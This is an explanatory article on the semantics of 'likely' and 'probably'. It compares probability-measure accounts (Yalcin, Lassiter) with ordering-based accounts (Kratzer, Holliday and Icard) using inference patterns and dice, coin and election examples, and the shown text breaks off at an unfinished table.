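# Degree semantics for "likely" and "probably" compared with numerical probability statements

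## What "likely" and "70% likely" say, and what is in dispute

Degree semantics is the branch of linguistics that uses scales to explain words such as "tall", "heavy" and "expensive". On this approach, a person is tall if their height is far enough up the scale of heights. Since the late 2000s, linguists and philosophers have debated whether "likely" and "probably" work the same way and, if so, what sort of scale they involve. One answer is the numerical scale of probability, from 0 to 1. The other is that the words only rank one possibility above another, and that expressions such as "70%" add the numbers.

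The answer matters when people compare warnings. Suppose one speaker says that a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence is likely, and another says that its probability is 10%. These statements seem to contradict each other, and they do if "likely" makes a claim about the same scale as 10% and that claim excludes 10%. Linguists disagree about whether "likely" makes a claim about that scale, and whether the claim excludes 10% depends on how probable something must be to count as likely.

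The philosopher Seth Yalcin and the linguist Daniel Lassiter developed the probability-scale view, on which "likely" maps a proposition to a degree and the degrees are probabilities. On the comparative-ordering view, the meaning of "likely" requires only a ranking of propositions as more or less likely, without numbers. The linguist Angelika Kratzer began this line of work, and Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard later corrected its logic.

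### Propositions, measures and rankings

Both views start by treating the meaning of a sentence as a proposition, the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true. A possible world is a complete way things could be. If we roll a die once and ignore everything except the face that comes up, there are six worlds. "The die lands even" is the set {2, 4, 6}, and "the die lands on a prime" is {2, 3, 5}. Six worlds yield 64 propositions, including the empty set, which is a contradiction, and the full set, which is true whatever happens.

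A finitely additive measure assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1. The full set gets 1, and when two propositions exclude each other their probabilities add up:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), provided that A and B have no world in common.

On a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so "five or six" has probability 1/3 and "even" has probability 1/2. "Prime" also has probability 1/2, but "even or prime" has probability 5/6 rather than 1, because 2 is both even and prime, and adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

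A ranking of propositions specifies, for pairs of them, whether one is at least as likely as the other, but assigns no numbers. *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals* (Holliday and Icard 2013) compares models that use rankings with models that use numerical measures. Rankings can still obey strict rules. The most important here is qualitative additivity, under which a comparison of A with B depends only on the parts they do not share. For a die roll, "even" and "prime" share the 2, so "even" is at least as likely as "prime" exactly when "four or six" is at least as likely as "three or five". Any ranking that comes from a finitely additive measure obeys this rule, but one can accept the rule without having a measure in mind.

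A ranking may also leave some pairs of propositions unordered, but a single probability measure orders every pair, because one of any two numbers is at least as great as the other. Theorists who want both probabilities and unordered pairs can use a set of probability measures and count A as at least as likely as B only if every measure in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B.

Some theories start with a world ordering, which ranks single worlds (on the die, single faces). They then need a lifting, a rule that turns the ranking of worlds into a ranking of propositions. The choice of rule matters because the world ordering alone does not determine every comparison between propositions. If 6 is more likely than 5, and 5 more likely than 4, 6 may or may not be more likely than "four or five".

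Ranking propositions by how likely they are does not determine their probabilities, as two loaded dice show. On the first, the 6 has probability 0.6 and every other face 0.08. On the second, the 6 has probability 0.9 and every other face 0.02. On both dice, any proposition that includes the 6 is more likely than any that omits it. Between two propositions that both include the 6, or both omit it, the one with more faces is more likely. All 64 propositions therefore have the same order on both dice, but the probability of "even" is 0.76 on the first and 0.94 on the second.

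### Gradable words and their scales

*Graded modality*, a 2020 handbook chapter, describes a tradition of analysing likelihood by analogy with height, weight and temperature. Solt (2014), in *Measurement scales in natural language*, defines a scale as a set of degrees, an ordering of those degrees, and a dimension such as height. For height, a measure function assigns each person a degree. The comparative "Anna is taller than Zoe" is true if Anna's degree is above Zoe's. A measure phrase, such as "1.7 metres" in "Anna is 1.7 metres tall", states the degree directly. The positive form, "Anna is tall", has no "more", "very" or number. It is true if Anna's height exceeds a threshold that varies with context, so a tall jockey may be a short basketball player.

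"Likely" can appear in a comparative ("more likely than"), with a measure phrase ("70% likely"), or in the bare positive form ("rain is likely"). The comparative does not imply the positive form. As Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood observe in *Confidence Reports*, "Mary is taller than Sue" leaves open whether Mary is tall. Similarly, snow can be more likely than hail when neither is likely. The adverb "probably" doesn't take measure phrases such as "70%", but theorists usually give it the same analysis as the bare "likely".

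Degrees need not be numbers. Solt traces to Max Cresswell the proposal that Anna's degree of height is simply the set of individuals exactly as tall as Anna. The same construction works for propositions, so that the degree of "even" is the set of all propositions exactly as likely as "even". On either of the loaded dice this sorts the 64 propositions into twelve degrees, and "even" falls in the ninth from the bottom. A defender of the comparative-ordering view can therefore talk of degrees as freely as anyone else. (Some linguists do without degrees even for "tall". On their account the adjective just divides a group into the tall, the not tall and those in between.)

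The disagreement is about the type of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the degrees has meaning, as with finishing places in a race, and "more likely than" requires only order. On an interval scale, the distances between degrees also have meaning. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as height, has a zero that is not arbitrary, so "twice as tall" makes sense.

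Height has a ratio scale because the things measured can be combined so that their heights add up, as when two people lie end to end. For propositions, the natural counterpart is joining mutually exclusive outcomes with "or", and finite additivity is the rule that their probabilities then add up. The twelve degrees of the loaded dice form only an ordinal scale, so the figures 0.76 and 0.94, which belong to a ratio scale, cannot be recovered from them.

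### What the bare word claims

A common gloss on the probability-scale view is that it makes "likely" the name of a number, somewhere around 70%. This is a mistake, and the comparison with "tall" shows why, since "tall" does not name a height. *Talking about probability* (2015) gives the rule in a line: an event is likely if its probability exceeds a threshold that varies with context. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, proposed a fixed threshold for "probably":

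"Probably A" is true, relative to a probability measure P, if and only if P(A) > 1/2.

By this rule, "the die will probably land even" is true of both loaded dice, and it would still be true if the probability of "even" were 0.51. It is false of the fair die, where that probability is exactly 1/2. The sentence rules out only probabilities at or below the threshold.

Holliday and Icard's formal language has no such number, and "probably A" abbreviates "A is more likely than not-A". But under any finitely additive probability measure, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, so A is more likely than not-A exactly when P(A) exceeds 1/2. The two clauses therefore give the same result for every die. This makes sentences with a bare "probably" poor evidence for choosing between the views, and the evidence has to come from comparisons, measure phrases and how the threshold behaves. Cariani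 and colleagues propose that "it's likely to rain" uses only an ordering, and that numbers enter when an expression in the sentence, such as "85%", requires them.

If "likely" means more likely than not, the two speakers contradict each other on both views, because a 10% probability of catastrophe leaves a 90% probability that it won't happen. If the threshold for "likely" can fall below 10%, both speakers may be right. Experiments cited in *Talking about probability* give this some plausibility, since people's willingness to call an outcome likely varied with the alternatives they compared it with. A 10% probability implies that catastrophe is less likely than not, whereas "likely" doesn't imply a particular number, so the first speaker can reject 10% without having another number to offer.

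### Meaning, belief and inference

Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on what their words mean. People arguing about probability words easily confuse this with what the speaker believes or what a hearer concludes.

"Rain is likely" does not seem to mean the same as "I am fairly confident of rain". Yalcin points out that "Suppose it is not raining and it is likely that it is raining" is defective. But "Suppose it is not raining and I am confident that it is raining" is fine, because it only asks the hearer to imagine the speaker making a mistake. If "likely" reported the speaker's confidence, the two sentences should sound equally good.

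People's beliefs about what is likely can also be incoherent, even though the meaning of "likely" is coherent. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects judged a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. Cariani and colleagues use the standard example of Linda: someone might be confident that she is a feminist bank teller without being confident that she is a bank teller. They want a theory that can describe such a person truthfully and still make it impossible for "A and B" to be more likely than "A". Holliday and Icard warn that a linguist who took the logic of "likely" directly from such experimental answers would end up with "no logic to speak of".

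Even for a coherent speaker, the link between belief and the content of a probability statement needs an argument. *Triviality results for probabilistic modals* starts from the natural suggestion that someone should believe there is a 50% probability of rain if and only if their credence (degree of belief) in rain is 50%. It then examines what systematic principles could connect the two. The speaker who puts catastrophe at 10% may be reporting their own credence or repeating a model's output.

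Hearers also infer more than the sentence means. Someone who hears that a catastrophe is likely will often infer that the speaker is not certain of it, reasoning that a speaker who was certain would have said so. The threshold rule does not imply this uncertainty, since a probability of 0.99 is also above the threshold. Yalcin, who separates the meaning of a clause from what an utterance of it communicates, discusses a related effect with "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease". People hear the sentence as a research finding, although on Yalcin's account "may" only marks a possibility as open. Yalcin's explanation is that in such conversations people try to keep their shared assumptions in line with what the relevant experts know. A warning about AI from a researcher in the field could easily gain authority in the same way.

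Philosophers also disagree about whether these sentences state facts. As Botting (2018) explains in *Toulmin's modal qualifiers*, Stephen Toulmin treats "It will probably rain this evening" as a guarded assertion that it will rain, in which "probably" supplies the guard without adding to what the speaker asserts. Yalcin favours an account of "might" on which the speaker expresses a state of mind rather than describing one. The dispute over scales and orderings arises whether these sentences state facts or express attitudes.

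### Early doubts about the mathematical reading

For most of the twentieth century, the probability-scale view would have seemed odd. Hamblin (1959), in *The Modal "Probably"*, had no complaint about probability theory as mathematics, but thought that someone who says "I shall probably be in the library this afternoon" is not "even vaguely" using the numerical concept.

Koopman (1940), in *The Axioms and Algebra of Intuitive Probability*, had raised a deeper doubt, about thought more than about English. Koopman held that a numerical probability is a construct, which mathematicians derive under very special conditions from a more basic intuition that one hypothesis, on its evidence, is no more probable than another on its own evidence. *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, a textbook chapter that covers Koopman's theory, gives the conditions. Koopman does not assume that every pair of hypotheses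 is comparable. To reach numbers, Koopman adds the axiom that for every whole number n there are n statements that exclude one another and are equally probable, given that one of them is true. These statements work like the tickets of a fair lottery, whose known odds can be used to measure the probability of other propositions. The resulting numbers never reverse a comparison, but they can be equal for two hypotheses even when one is strictly more probable than the other.

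Kratzer (2012) wrote in *The Notional Category of Modality* that knowing a language does not by itself give speakers "the precise quantitative notions of probability and desirability" of mathematicians and scientists. Kratzer's own account ranks worlds by how normal they are, though Marushak notes in *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* that Kratzer had allowed for a quantitative account in 1986.

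Hamblin's doubt seems the weakest of these, because people use "tall" competently without any theory of measurement, and a semantic theory need not describe what a speaker is thinking. Koopman's would still stand if the probability-scale view were correct, since English could have a numerical scale that people built up from comparisons. Kratzer's is the hardest to set aside, because it concerns linguistic competence, which is what semantics tries to describe. It also fits the way semanticists have tended to work. Holliday and Icard recall that Cresswell, in early work on "tall", was reluctant to insist even that "taller than" be transitive, and that Emmon Bach, writing on tense, asked whether questions about the Big Bang are linguistic questions.

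Opinion has nonetheless moved a long way towards theories based on probability. Marushak gives two reasons: theories without numbers have trouble with sentences like "there is a 70% chance of rain", and Kratzer's ranking allows plainly bad inferences about whether one thing is as likely as another.

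## The view that "likely" measures probability: Yalcin and Lassiter

The probability-scale view began as an objection to the logic of Kratzer's theory, then the leading account of "might", "must" and "probably". Yalcin, in work from 2006 onwards, and then Lassiter argued that the theory supports conclusions about likelihood that any speaker would reject. They proposed replacing its ranking of worlds with a probability measure.

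### Kratzer's ranking of worlds

Kratzer's 1991 theory begins with an ordering source, a set of propositions that the conversational context supplies. When people talk about what is likely, these propositions describe the normal course of events, for instance that the buses run on time and the power stays on. In Marushak's presentation, one world ranks at least as high as another if every ordering-source proposition true in the second is also true in the first. A world with punctual buses and a power cut therefore ranks below a world with punctual buses and no power cut. The first world is not comparable with a world that has late buses and no power cut, because each is normal in a way the other is not.

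Getting from worlds to propositions takes a lifting. Kratzer took one from the philosopher David Lewis, who had designed it in 1973 for comparing how possible things are:

A is at least as likely as B if and only if, for every world in B, there is a world in A that ranks at least as high.

A is more likely than B if A is at least as likely as B but B is not at least as likely as A. In simple cases, this means comparing the most normal way for A to happen with the most normal way for B to happen. The results are often sensible. For example, "the bus is late" counts as more likely than "the bus is late and the power is out", because a late bus alone is a smaller departure from normal than a late bus and a power cut together.

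The theory also accounts for many uses of modal words with few assumptions. The same definitions give the "must" of "they must be home by now" when the ordering source is the normal course of events, and the "must" of "you must pay the fine" when it is a body of law.

### The disjunction problem

A fair coin toss is a counterexample to the rule. Suppose there are two worlds, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails. They are equally normal, so they rank equally. The proposition "heads or tails" contains both worlds. Since the heads world ranks at least as high as every world in "heads or tails", the rule makes "heads" at least as likely as "heads or tails", which is certain.

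The coin example is an instance of a general pattern called the disjunction problem. If A is at least as likely as B and at least as likely as C, Kratzer's rule makes A at least as likely as "B or C". Any world in "B or C" belongs to B or to C, so one of the two premises guarantees an A-world that ranks at least as high. This holds for any ranking, so no choice of ordering source can block the inference. Holliday and Icard point out that the pattern is the key axiom in a complete logic for the rule, a short list of principles that together entail every other inference the rule supports.

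Ranking the two coin worlds differently would not help a defender. If heads ranks above tails, the coin is no longer fair. If the two are incomparable, neither is at least as likely as the other, although people would say they are equally likely. Only a tie treats the coin as fair, and a tie leads to the absurd result.

The problem is that a single A-world can match any number of B-worlds. The rule takes account of how normal the best A-world is but not of how many ways B can happen. This may be harmless for comparisons of possibility, which were Lewis's concern, but it makes the rule fail for likelihood, because one outcome is often more likely than another precisely because it can happen in more ways.

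Kratzer proposed a different lifting in 2012, which sets aside the worlds that A and B share:

A is at least as likely as B unless some world in B but not A ranks strictly above every world in A but not B.

This gives the right result for the coin. Removing the shared heads world leaves "heads" with no worlds and "heads or tails" with the tails world. The tails world trivially outranks every world left in "heads", because there are none, so "heads" is not at least as likely as "heads or tails".

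But the revision only helps when the propositions overlap. Lassiter observed that the disjunction problem returns when A excludes both B and C. For a fair die, "one" and "two or higher" share no worlds, so the 2012 rule has nothing to set aside. All six faces tie, so no face ranks strictly above another. The rule therefore makes each proposition at least as likely as the other, which means they are equally likely, though their probabilities are one in six and five in six. If "probably" means "more likely than not", then "The die will probably land on two or higher" is false. The rule also makes any single ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery as likely to win as the other 999,999 together.

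Treating the faces as incomparable instead of tied makes no difference here, because the rule asks only whether some face strictly outranks the rest.

### Probabilities as truth conditions

The probability-scale view replaces the ranking and the lifting with a finitely additive measure P:

- "A is at least as likely as B" is true if and only if P(A) ≥ P(B).
- "A is more likely than B" is true if and only if P(A) > P(B).
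- "A is likely" is true if and only if P(A) > t, where t is the threshold.

Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, applies the threshold of 1/2 to both "it is likely that" and "probably", whereas Lassiter lets the threshold for "likely" vary with context. In the coin example, heads and tails each have probability 1/2 and "heads or tails" has probability 1, so "heads or tails" is more likely than either outcome alone. In the die example, "two or higher" is more likely than "one" because its probability is 5/6 rather than 1/6.

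A semantics that assigns numbers to propositions can still have the problem with the coin. Hamblin, who doubted that "probably" has anything to do with mathematical probability, used possibility measures, which run from 0 to 1 as probabilities do but give "A or B" the higher of the two values instead of their sum. If heads and tails have the same value, "heads or tails" therefore has that value too. Holliday and Icard record that Yalcin found faults of this kind in both Hamblin's semantics and Kratzer's. The rule of addition removes them, because under it every further way for something to happen can raise its probability.

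The clauses leave open where P comes from. On Yalcin's account, a sentence is true or false relative to a body of information, which for probability words is a probability space with three parts. The first divides the possible worlds into cells, as finely as the inquiry requires. The second picks out the cells that are still live possibilities. The third assigns each live cell a number, and the numbers sum to 1. A forecaster might give the cells "dry", "light rain" and "heavy rain" the numbers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The probability of rain is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and "it will probably rain" is true relative to the forecaster's information. "It will rain before noon" has no probability, because the cells don't distinguish morning rain from evening rain.

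Yalcin keeps a separate list of live cells, rather than defining them as the cells with a probability above zero, because something with probability zero can still happen. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that it hits any one exact point is zero, but it will hit some point.

This account explains why "Suppose it is not raining and it is likely that it is raining" is defective. Supposing that it is not raining means considering a body of information that leaves open only possibilities without rain. Those possibilities carry all the probability, so rain has probability 0, which is below the threshold for "likely". No body of information can therefore satisfy both conjuncts.

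The account extends to conditionals, though Yalcin only sketched this in 2008. In his sketch, "if" moves the evaluation to a nearby probability space in which the antecedent holds throughout. For plain factual antecedents, the new probabilities are the old ones conditional on the antecedent. For example, the probability that a fair die landed on four or six is 1/3, but it rises to 2/3 given that the die landed even. The account therefore correctly predicts that "If the die landed even, it probably landed on four or six" is true.

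Yalcin and Lassiter give the same semantics for comparatives such as "more likely than" but disagree about "might". In Yalcin's preferred semantics, "it might be that A" requires only that A holds in some live possibility, whatever its probability. Lassiter's 2011 dissertation follows the philosopher Eric Swanson in requiring that the probability of A exceed a threshold, and "must" then requires a probability close enough to 1. Holliday and Icard note that, with such a threshold, A can be more likely than B even though "it might be that A" is false. Suppose that Ada holds two of the thousand tickets in a raffle and Ben holds one. Ada is more likely to win than Ben, but if the threshold for "might" is 1%, it is false that Ada might win. Yalcin's semantics avoids this result and seems better for such cases, though Lassiter could reply that speakers would lower the threshold as soon as they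 began to compare Ada's and Ben's chances.

### Yalcin's test patterns

Semanticists usually test a theory of meaning by checking whether it makes valid the inferences that speakers clearly accept and invalid the ones they clearly reject. Yalcin's *Probability Operators* (2010) examines what formal structure the logic of "probably" and "likely" requires, and lists valid inference patterns V1 to V12 and invalid patterns I1 to I3. Holliday and Icard add V13, a valid pattern that Lassiter suggested to them. The table gives ten of the valid patterns and all three invalid ones, with "probable" meaning more likely than not. A "yes" means that the theory makes the pattern valid.

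| Pattern | In words | Kratzer's 1991 rule | Probability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | If A is probable, not-A is not probable. | yes | yes |
| V2 | If "A and B" is probable, A is probable and B is probable. | yes | yes |
| V3 | If A is probable, "A or B" is probable. | yes | yes |
| V4 | Anything is at least as likely as a contradiction. | yes | yes |
| V5 | A tautology is at least as likely as anything. | yes | yes |
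| V6 | If A holds in every live possibility, A is probable. | yes | yes |
| V7 | If A is probable, A holds in some live possibility. | yes | yes |
| V11 | If B is at least as likely as A, and A is probable, B is probable. | no | yes |
| V12 | If B is at least as likely as A, and A is at least as likely as not-A, B is at least as likely as not-B. | yes | yes |
| V13 | If "A and not B" is more likely than a contradiction, "A or B" is more likely than B. | no | yes |
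| I1 | If A is at least as likely as B and as C, it is at least as likely as "B or C". | yes | no |
| I2 | If A is at least as likely as not-A, it is at least as likely as anything. | yes | no |
| I3 | If A is probable, it is at least as likely as anything. | yes | no |

In Marushak's example of V11, rain is at least as likely as high winds, and high winds are likely, so rain is likely. If high winds have probability 0.6, then rain has probability 0.6 or more. This is above the threshold of 1/2, so the conclusion must be true. The same reasoning works for any probability above the threshold.

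For I1, take an election with three candidates, in which Abe's probability of winning is 0.4 and Bea and Cal have 0.3 each. Abe is at least as likely to win as Bea, and at least as likely to win as Cal. But the probability that Bea or Cal wins is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is more than 0.4. One such case is enough to make the pattern invalid. (In some elections the conclusion happens to be true, for example if Abe has 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.)

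Under Kratzer's 1991 rule, the fair coin is a counterexample to both V11 and V13. "Heads or tails" is certain, and so probable, and the rule makes heads at least as likely as "heads or tails". By V11, heads should then be probable, but it is only as likely as tails. By V13, "heads or tails" should be strictly more likely than heads, because tails is possible and "heads" excludes it, but the rule makes them equally likely. V13 holds on a probability measure because P(A or B) equals P(B) plus P(A and not B), and so exceeds P(B) whenever P(A and not B) is above zero.

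A semantics based on a finitely additive measure validates all the patterns that should be valid (V1 to V13) and none of the invalid ones (I1 to I3). Kratzer's 1991 rule validates all of V1 to V13 except V11 and V13, but it also wrongly validates I1 to I3.

The perfect score depends on where the threshold lies. V11 holds for any threshold, as long as it is the same for A and B. But if "likely" only requires a probability above 0.3, then both heads and tails are likely when a fair coin is tossed, and V1 is false. A defender of the probability-scale view who wants thresholds below 1/2 has to give up V1 for "likely" but could keep it for "probably". That may be the right result, because we can call each of two strong favourites in a race a likely winner without sounding contradictory, while "Abe will probably win and Bea will probably win" sounds wrong if only one of them can win.

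A probability measure is sufficient to account for the patterns on the list, which was enough to beat the theory Yalcin was criticising. But these patterns don't require probabilities, since Holliday and Icard later matched the score with a lifting that uses only a ranking of worlds.

### Lassiter's argument from scales

Lassiter reached the same clauses by studying adjectives. Most earlier work on modality concentrated on auxiliaries such as "must", "might" and "ought". In *Graded Modality*, Lassiter (2017) argues that these are a small and unrepresentative sample, and that linguists should also study gradable expressions such as "more likely than", "quite possible" and "very good". The plan, which reverses the usual order of explanation, is to work out the scales for the gradable words first and then use their logical links with the auxiliaries to infer what "must" and "might" mean. If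 "it must be raining" entails "it is likely to be raining", for example, a scale for "likely" limits what "must" can mean. Corfield's reading notes, *Lassiter, Graded Modality*, quote Lassiter's advice to give up the assumption that modals are "a complicated sort of quantifiers", that is, words like "some" and "all" but ranging over possible worlds.

Part of the argument compares "likely" with "better". If staying at home is better than going to the cinema and better than going to the pub, then it is better than going to the cinema or the pub. The same inference fails for "more likely", as the election example showed. Lassiter (2011), in *Measurement and Modality*, counts this as the most important difference between the two words. Kratzer's theory uses one lifting for both, so it correctly predicts the inference for "better" but wrongly predicts it for "more likely".

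Lassiter connects the difference with a familiar one among ordinary adjectives. Weight is additive, so two ten-kilogram sacks together weigh twenty kilograms. Temperature is not, since two buckets of water at 40 degrees are still at 40 degrees when poured together. On this account, likelihood behaves like weight and goodness like temperature. This explanation has some independent support, because the same division exists among words unrelated to possibility.

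The other part concerns the ends of the scale. Linguists test whether a scale has a top by checking which modifiers an adjective accepts. "Completely full" and "perfectly flat" make sense but "completely tall" does not, which suggests that fullness and flatness have a maximum and height has none. In an earlier paper, *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure*, Lassiter placed "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" on a single scale with both a bottom and a top. On this scale, anything above the bottom is possible, only what reaches the top is certain, and the threshold for "likely" lies between them.

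These two properties are enough to turn degrees of likelihood into probabilities. If every proposition has a degree, with 0 for contradictions and some maximum M for tautologies, and the degrees of two mutually exclusive propositions add up to the degree of their disjunction, then every degree can be divided by M. Tautologies then get 1, all other propositions get a number from 0 to 1, and the addition rule still holds, so the result is a finitely additive probability measure. Heights have a zero and are additive, but they have no maximum to divide by, so they can't be turned into probabilities this way. Lassiter regards this as the dissertation's main result about words for likelihood. Since the scale is provably equivalent to a probability measure, Lassiter writes, "we have little choice but to embrace a probabilistic semantics" for auxiliaries such as "might" and "must" too.

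This is the best case for the view because it doesn't depend on Kratzer's theory being the only alternative. If the meaning of "likely" involves an additive scale with two ends, then "likely" measures probability, whether or not speakers have heard of probability theory. This would also answer Kratzer's worry that linguistic knowledge alone cannot provide a precise quantitative notion, since speakers would acquire one by learning how "likely" combines with "completely", "more" and "or".

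But both premises can be challenged. "Completely certain" is good English, while "completely likely" is odd, so the evidence that the scale has a maximum comes largely from "certain". It counts as evidence about "likely" only if the two words share a scale. Critics of Lassiter have proposed that "certain" measures confidence instead, in which case its maximum need not be the maximum for "likely". Holliday and Icard call the debate over whether "likely" has a closed scale lively and take no side.

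The failure of I1 shows that likelihood does not work like temperature, but it does not show that the degrees of exclusive propositions can be added together, because a scale could avoid the disjunction problem and still have no meaningful sums. Lassiter supports additivity with theorems from the mathematical theory of measurement, which state conditions on an ordering that guarantee an additive scale. Holliday and Icard doubt that speakers' intuitions about "at least as likely as" support those conditions.

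### Propositions that cannot be compared

A single measure orders any two propositions to which it assigns numbers. Marushak calls this the comparability principle, and it has had opponents since at least 1921, when John Maynard Keynes argued against it. For example, a sensible person might refuse to say whether a war in Europe in the next fifty years is more likely than a cure for Alzheimer's disease, less likely, or exactly as likely.

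Lassiter's dissertation offers a version of the view for people who share these doubts. It uses a set of probability measures, and A counts as at least as likely as B only if every measure in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B.

Suppose all anyone knows about a bent coin is that its probability of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. The set contains a measure for each value in that range, and every measure assigns 1/6 to each face of a separate, fair die. "The coin lands heads" is more likely than "the die lands on five or six", because even 0.4 is above 1/3. It is less likely than "the die lands on two or higher", because even 0.7 is below 5/6. But it cannot be compared with "the die lands even", because some measures put heads above 1/2 and others below, so neither proposition is at least as likely as the other.

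Incomparability differs from a tie, because making one of two tied propositions slightly more likely breaks the tie. If we replace "the die lands even" with an event whose probability is 0.51, the bent coin is still incomparable with it. This fits how people respond to the question about the war and the cure, where making the war very slightly more probable would not settle the matter.

Using a set of measures does not change the results on Yalcin's list. V11 still holds, because if every measure gives rain at least as high a probability as high winds, then any measure that puts high winds above 1/2 also puts rain above 1/2. I1 still fails, because a set may contain just one measure, in which case the three-candidate election is still a counterexample. The only principle lost is comparability, which its critics do not want to keep.

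A definition of "more likely than" must settle how many measures in the set have to favour the likelier outcome. Under the reading "at least as likely as, but not the reverse", heads is more likely than tails if at least one measure favours heads and none favours tails, even if all the others treat the coin as fair. A stricter definition would require every measure to favour heads. The two definitions agree in most ordinary cases, but the first can make "more likely" true with little support.

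A set of measures also treats every value from 0.4 to 0.7 alike, even if the evidence makes 0.55 far more plausible than 0.4. Lassiter has since written a paper on moving from sets of measures to hierarchical Bayesian models, which can represent this difference by placing a further probability distribution over the candidate values. But averaging over that distribution gives heads a single probability again, so someone who rejects comparability would have to explain why speakers don't use the average.

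### When people break the rules of probability

Both versions rule out some combinations of comparisons that people sometimes assert. In the best-known case, many subjects in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

No probability measure can make it more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. If she is a teller, she either is or is not a feminist, so P(teller) = P(feminist teller) + P(teller who is not a feminist). Probabilities are never negative, so P(feminist teller) cannot exceed P(teller). If the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05, the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is at most 0.05, however sure we are that she is a feminist.

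Tversky had reported a different kind of violation in 1969. Subjects who chose between pairs of gambles sometimes had circular preferences, preferring each gamble in a series to the next and the last to the first. Comparisons that depend on numbers cannot be circular. This is weaker evidence about "likely" than the Linda result, because a choice between gambles depends on the prizes as well as the odds. Holliday and Icard still cite both findings when they warn against taking the logic of "likely" directly from such answers.

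The natural reply is that people can make reasoning errors with a word without changing what it means. Someone who works out 17 × 24 and gets 398 has made a mistake, and we can call it a mistake only because "times" means multiplication. Similarly, if "more likely" allowed a conjunction to be more likely than one of its parts, the subjects' answers about Linda could have been correct, and psychologists would have had no fallacy to explain. Some subjects may also have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case their answers broke no rule of probability.

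The objection also doesn't support any rival theory that semanticists have taken seriously. Kratzer's 1991 rule likewise implies that a conjunction is never more likely than one of its parts, and that "at least as likely as" is transitive. Both principles are axioms in the complete logic for that rule. A linguist who rejects probability measures because of the Linda case would have to reject Kratzer's ranking of worlds for the same reason.

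People who give this reply need a principled way to decide which judgments count as evidence. Yalcin's test patterns also rest on what speakers find acceptable, so it would be unfair to accept the judgments that favour probability and dismiss the others as mistakes. A reasonable test is whether speakers keep a judgment once they see clearly what it involves. The rejection of I1 passes this test, because nobody who thinks about the coin for longer starts to believe that heads is as likely as "heads or tails". The answers about Linda are much less stable, because it is hard to keep saying that the narrower description is more likely after seeing that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

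This test works for short patterns, such as those on Yalcin's list. Finite additivity also rules out longer combinations of comparisons, and Holliday and Icard doubt that English speakers have firm intuitions about even the simplest of these. A speaker who accepts such a combination may be making a mistake, but a defender of the probability-scale view can only assume so by presupposing that "likely" obeys finite additivity.

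## The view that "likely" only orders possibilities: Holliday and Icard

Kratzer's ranking of worlds gives the wrong results for Yalcin's inference patterns, but a theory can get them right without finite additivity. Holliday and Icard showed this by constructing three alternatives to the probability-scale view. One assigns propositions numbers that need not be additive, another ranks propositions directly, and the third keeps a ranking of worlds but changes how a ranking of propositions is derived from it.

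### Additivity without sums

The alternatives all satisfy qualitative additivity, the rule that a comparison of A with B depends only on the parts they do not share. Holliday and Icard support this rule with an example. Suppose someone says that the World Cup winner is at least as likely to be Brazil or Qatar as it is to be the United States or Qatar. Qatar is on both sides, so this seems to mean that Brazil is at least as likely to win as the United States. In a preliminary online survey, every participant agreed that claims like these are equivalent.

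In the version with numbers, a measure µ gives a contradiction 0, a tautology 1 and every other proposition a number from 0 to 1, on one condition:

µ(A) ≥ µ(B) if and only if µ(A and not B) ≥ µ(B and not A).

Squaring ordinary probabilities is an easy way to get such a measure. For a fair coin, heads and tails then get 0.25 each and "heads or tails" gets 1. The two smaller numbers don't add up to the larger one, but the propositions stay in the same order, because squaring never changes which of two probabilities is greater.

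The direct ranking does without numbers. It has to meet four conditions:

- Every proposition is at least as likely as a contradiction.
- A contradiction is not at least as likely as a tautology.
- If A is at least as likely as B, and B at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
- The ranking obeys qualitative additivity.

The philosopher Haim Gaifman regards these conditions as the "hard core for the logic of uncertain reasoning". The conditions do not require every pair of propositions to be comparable, so a speaker need not rank the European war against the Alzheimer's cure.

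These conditions already produce the inferences that Kratzer's 1991 rule missed. For V11, suppose that rain is at least as likely as high winds. The unshared parts are "rain without high winds" and "high winds without rain". The same two parts separate "no high winds" from "no rain", so "no high winds" must be at least as likely as "no rain". If high winds are also more likely than not, then rain is at least as likely as high winds, which are more likely than no high winds, which is at least as likely as no rain. Rain is therefore more likely than not.

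V13 follows in one step, because removing what "A or B" and B share leaves "A and not B" on one side and nothing on the other. So "A or B" is more likely than B exactly when "A and not B" is more likely than a contradiction. The fair coin is still a counterexample to the bad pattern I1, because removing heads from both "heads" and "heads or tails" leaves a contradiction to compare with tails. Holliday and Icard show that all three constructions give the right answer on every pattern, V1 to V13 and I1 to I3.

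Holliday and Icard expect some readers to object that a theory should derive a ranking of propositions from something more basic. Ding, Icard and Holliday (2021) raise this objection themselves in *Regularity and Relative Likelihood*, saying that the direct ranking is too close to syntax because theorists get out exactly the logic they put in. The objection has some force, but it also applies to probability measures, since the theorist has to stipulate finite additivity. A ranking of worlds would do better if the right comparisons followed from it without further stipulation.

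### Matching worlds one to one

Kratzer's 1991 rule failed because it let one A-world match any number of B-worlds. Holliday and Icard's new lifting forbids this:

A is at least as likely as B if and only if we can pair every B-world with an A-world that ranks at least as high, without using any A-world twice.

On a fair coin, the single heads world cannot be matched with both worlds in "heads or tails", so heads is less likely. On a fair die, all the faces are equally likely, so the lifting counts faces. It ranks "two or higher", which has five faces, above "one", which has one. Even Kratzer's 2012 rule failed to give this result.

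The lifting is more cautious when some worlds outrank others. Suppose there are four worlds, ranked from highest to lowest as a, b, c and d.

| Propositions compared | Kratzer's 1991 rule | New lifting |
|---|---|---|
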